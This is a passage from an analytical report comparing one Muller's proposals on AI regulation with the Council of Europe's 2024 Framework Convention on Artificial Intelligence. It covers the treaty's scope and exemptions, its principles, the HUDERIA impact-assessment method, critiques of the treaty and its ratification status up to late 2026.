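Non-experimentation is the newest of the three. Its closest precedent in her 2020 report is the condition that any exceptional use of the most dangerous systems take place in a controlled environment. In 2023 she extended the idea to an ordinary consumer app, because companies were releasing chatbots to millions of people while still finding out what the chatbots would do.

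She also proposed principles for states to follow, whereas in 2020 she had proposed rights for individuals. This may have been a practical choice. Two weeks before the plenary, European leaders meeting in Reykjavik had already called the future treaty a "Framework Convention", and a list of new individual rights would have been hard to fit into one.

She had softened her position on brain-machine interfaces, which were among her red lines in 2020, and now asked only for expert advice on them. She asked for no outright bans in the intervention, although the delegations at the same meeting were discussing how to reword the draft article on bans and moratoria.

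## How does the 2024 convention compare with what she asked for?

The Framework Convention covers most of what Muller asked for, but usually as a broad duty that each state can meet in its own way. It comes closest on impact assessment, since states must have measures to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty bans no use of AI, places no duties directly on companies and contains no principle against experimenting on the public. It was not yet in force by late November 2026 because only the European Union and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it.

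### How the treaty works

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Union can join it in its own right. Parties must make sure that activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) to the treaty is not binding, but governments and courts can use it to interpret the text. It states that the drafters did not intend to create any new human rights. This rules out the five new or adapted rights that Muller listed in 2020, although some of their subjects, such as autonomy and transparency, appear in the treaty as principles.

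Most of the duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state can meet them with laws it already has, as long as those laws work for AI too. The measures can also be administrative, and they should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe.

Article 4 requires states to protect human rights when anyone develops or uses AI. Article 5 covers democratic institutions, the courts, and people's access to public debate and ability to form opinions freely. The treaty also sets out seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters kept these very general so that states could apply them as the technology changes.

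Muller's bail example from 2019 shows how the articles on remedies would work. If a court uses an AI score to decide whether to release a defendant, the state must ensure that someone documents how the system works and how it is used. The defendant should get enough of this information to contest the decision and must be able to complain to an authority. The drafters add that the safeguards should include human review, before or after the decision.

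However, these duties apply only if the system significantly affects human rights. The defendant's right to contest the decision also depends on whether the score "substantially informed" it. Each state decides what these terms mean, so a government could argue that the score was only one factor among many.

Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI. These measures must continue throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, states must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes.

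Each state has to designate an independent body to oversee compliance at home. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, the state also has to report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of all the states that have joined. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding, and individuals cannot bring complaints to it. People in Europe can still go to the Strasbourg court if a state's use of AI violates the ECHR, but people in Canada or Japan cannot.

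### Whom Article 3 covers

The treaty applies only to AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A program that predicts when a lift needs repair would normally fall outside it.

Public authorities, from national ministries to municipalities, must comply in full, as must companies acting on their behalf. A city therefore cannot avoid the treaty by hiring a contractor to screen benefit claims.

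**Other private companies** come under a looser rule. A state must "address risks and impacts" from their use of AI, but it can choose how. It must declare either that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, or that it will take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, such measures do not have to include new legislation and can be voluntary. A state may change its declaration at any time, but its existing human rights obligations still apply.

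The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations, which show how much the choice can matter. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies, as will the EU, mainly through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. If a private bank used AI to refuse loans and the refusals significantly affected human rights, Norway would have to make sure customers could get the information they need to contest them. Ukraine could in principle rely on guidelines for banks instead.

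A state may exempt activities that protect its **national security** interests from the treaty, whoever carries them out, but these activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. If a European security service scans faces in a crowd to protect those interests, Article 8 of the ECHR still applies, but the government does not have to meet the treaty's requirements on risk assessment and documentation.

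The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, so how much police work it covers depends on how broadly a government defines national security. In a case like Muller's Hong Kong example, the authorities could describe facial recognition at a protest as either ordinary police work or a national security measure.

**Research** on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once released, a system should in principle comply with the treaty, including in its design.

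**National defence** is outside the treaty altogether, though the drafters noted that other international law still applies to military AI.

### Muller's requests and the final text

The table covers the three principles Muller proposed in 2023 and three of her main requests from 2020.

| Request | Main provision | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-manipulation | Article 5 | Partly adopted | States must protect people's ability to form opinions freely, but no principle rules out manipulation |
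| Human agency | Articles 7 and 8 | Partly adopted | States must respect individual autonomy and provide oversight, but the text does not specify human oversight |
| Non-experimentation | Article 13 | Absent | The article encourages supervised testing and sets no limit on experiments with the public |
| Red lines | Article 16 | Partly adopted | States must consider bans in some cases, but the treaty names no use to ban |
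| Duties on companies | Article 3 | Partly adopted | States must address the risks but can choose how |
| Impact assessment | Article 16 | Adopted | States must have measures to assess impacts in the three areas Muller named |

The treaty's articles do not mention manipulation, but the Council of Europe's explanatory report does. In it, the drafters give AI's capacity for "imitation and manipulation" as a reason for including autonomy in the treaty. They also say that telling people they are dealing with a machine helps to prevent manipulation and deception. Such a notice would do little about the case Muller raised in 2023, because Snapchat's users presumably knew that My AI was a chatbot.

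Article 5 is closer to her older worry about Cambridge Analytica, since it concerns public debate and elections. But the drafters added that the article does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, including those on political advertising. A government can therefore cite the article to support restricting micro-targeting, or this caveat to defend not doing so.

The drafters came nearer to Muller's position on agency. They write that autonomy requires people to have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives, which is much like the right she proposed in 2020. The text is weaker on human oversight, which the drafters only encourage states to provide for under Article 8.

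The explanatory report also covers systems that make or inform decisions affecting human rights. Where appropriate, such a system should have built-in limits it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. This is the closest the drafters came to Muller's concern that developers could lose control of their most powerful systems, but it is not in the convention itself and deals with decisions about people. The convention's research exemption also leaves out much of what happens in a laboratory before release, when a developer may first discover that a system is hard to control.

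The convention reflects non-experimentation less than Muller's other requests. Article 13 calls on states to enable controlled environments where developers can test AI under a regulator's supervision, and the drafters mention "live experimentation" as one use for them. That is compatible with Muller's principle, but the article doesn't require companies to use a controlled environment.

The duty to test systems before release, where appropriate, helps somewhat, though testing cannot catch every fault. States must also take account of children's vulnerabilities, which could justify stricter rules for an app like My AI.

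The convention keeps the red lines mainly as a procedure. In its summary of the treaty, the Council of Europe uses the term "red lines" for the possibility of banning or suspending certain uses of AI. But under Article 16(4), a state must assess the need for a ban only where it already considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers facial recognition in public places compatible with all three therefore doesn't have to assess whether to ban it.

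The treaty also comes closest to Question Zero in its approach to bans. The drafters suggest checking whether other measures could reduce the risk, and lifting a ban once those measures work, whereas Muller's question applies even to flawless technology. Article 19 leaves some room for asking it, because it requires states to seek public discussion of important questions about AI, but only "as appropriate".

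Some of the other items on her 2020 list of red lines became transparency rules. States must have measures for identifying AI-generated content, which helps with deep fakes, and should seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI. The treaty has no provision on brain-machine interfaces, though the drafters list the Parliamentary Assembly's 2020 texts on them among the documents they took into account.

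### Impact assessment and HUDERIA

Article 16 turns the assessment duty Muller wanted into a duty on states. A state can meet it by requiring organisations to assess their own systems, by sorting types of AI into risk classes itself, or by doing both. It can also limit individual assessments to certain kinds of system. A company that uses AI might therefore never have to do its own assessment.

The drafters expected a common method to come later, as the CAHAI had proposed in 2020. The CAI adopted one in November 2024, called HUDERIA, short for "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment". An organisation using it first examines the system and its context to decide whether it needs a fuller assessment. It consults people the system may affect, then judges how likely, serious, widespread and reversible the possible harms are. It then draws up a plan to reduce them, and repeats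 the process as the system or its surroundings change.

HUDERIA is a practical method for the kind of assessment Muller had in mind, but it is not binding. States can use another method, and only national law can require anyone to use HUDERIA.

### Her commentary on the treaty

Muller posted ALLAI's commentary, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on AI*, on 19 May 2024, two days after the treaty's adoption. In it, she mainly recounts how the treaty came about and lists its general obligations and principles. She does not assess how strong the treaty is or return to the three principles she had proposed a year earlier.

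Muller writes that the treaty aims to address risks from AI whether public or private actors deploy it. This describes the aim fairly, and Article 3 requires every party to address risks from private companies' use of AI. But she also presents the principles as requirements for AI systems in general, when they apply to companies only if a state has decided to apply them. She does not mention this choice or the exemptions for national security, defence and research.

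Muller does not appear to have given a detailed public assessment of the treaty since. ALLAI's news list, which runs to June 2026, has no later item on the treaty. The open letters on the list are about the EU's AI Act, so they do not show whether ALLAI joined the civil society groups that objected to the treaty's exemptions. It may have signed such a letter without announcing it.

Her work on the AI Act affects the treaty indirectly, because the EU plans to apply the treaty to companies through that law. In March 2026 ALLAI published an open letter arguing that the act should remain horizontal, meaning that it applies across sectors. Narrowing the act would also weaken the EU's main way of carrying out the treaty.

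### Is the treaty too weak?

The legal affairs committee of the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly also criticized the treaty, and *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) presented its objections a month before the adoption. The committee called the looser rule for companies a "significant loophole", since private firms develop and use many AI systems. It also thought letting each state choose made it harder to predict which obligations would apply.

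The committee argued that this choice conflicts with human rights law, which already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. This slightly overstates the conflict, because Article 3 expressly preserves those obligations. The loophole concerns new requirements, such as documentation and risk management, which are still a large part of what the treaty adds.

The committee proposed limiting the security exemption to activities "necessary" to protect national security or defence, and deleting the separate exclusion of defence. It also wanted the convention to mention human review explicitly and to require states to create mechanisms for banning or suspending harmful uses of AI. The ministers made none of these changes. The articles on scope and bans hardly differ from those in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which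 the Assembly had received in March.

Ævarsdóttir also complained about how the negotiators reached their compromises. Only potential parties to the treaty could attend the drafting group, which settled some of the final wording on scope too late for the plenary to debate it meaningfully. As an observer, ALLAI would also have been excluded from those sessions.

The broad wording also makes the treaty difficult to enforce. If voluntary guidelines can count as an appropriate measure, it is hard to say when a state has done too little. The Conference of the Parties can criticise a weak approach, but it cannot order a government to change it.

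The case for flexibility is that the negotiating countries had different legal systems, and the drafters wanted a text that would work across them and for uses of AI as varied as border control and targeted advertising. A detailed treaty might have attracted only European states, and would then have added little for companies in the EU, where the AI Act already applies. Countries outside Europe would otherwise have had mostly non-binding principles. GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, points out that the treaty, unlike those earlier principles, imposes legal obligations, and describes it as reflecting "both ambition and compromise".

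Ævarsdóttir's committee accepted part of this argument. It saw the treaty's global reach as a strength, and expected reporting and peer pressure to improve how states deal with companies over time. It urged the Council of Europe's own members, when ratifying, to apply the full obligations to companies. States can also go further than the treaty requires.

The defenders are probably right that some countries would not have joined under a stricter text. But every party can use the flexibility, including European states that might have accepted stricter terms. The defenders' argument also depends on whether countries outside Europe ratify the convention.

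### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The signatories are 15 Council of Europe member states, five other countries and the EU. No EU member state has signed separately, so the treaty would apply in the Netherlands through the EU, within the limits of the EU's powers.

Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations. Five of them have signed the convention: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the five has ratified it, so even with its flexible wording, the convention does not yet bind any country outside Europe.

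The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The Council of Europe's list for November shows no further ratification up to the 27th. Five signatories must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, three or more of them Council of Europe members, and a three-month wait then follows (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs three ratifications, at least two of them from member states. Even if all three came in December 2026, it could not enter into force before March 2027.
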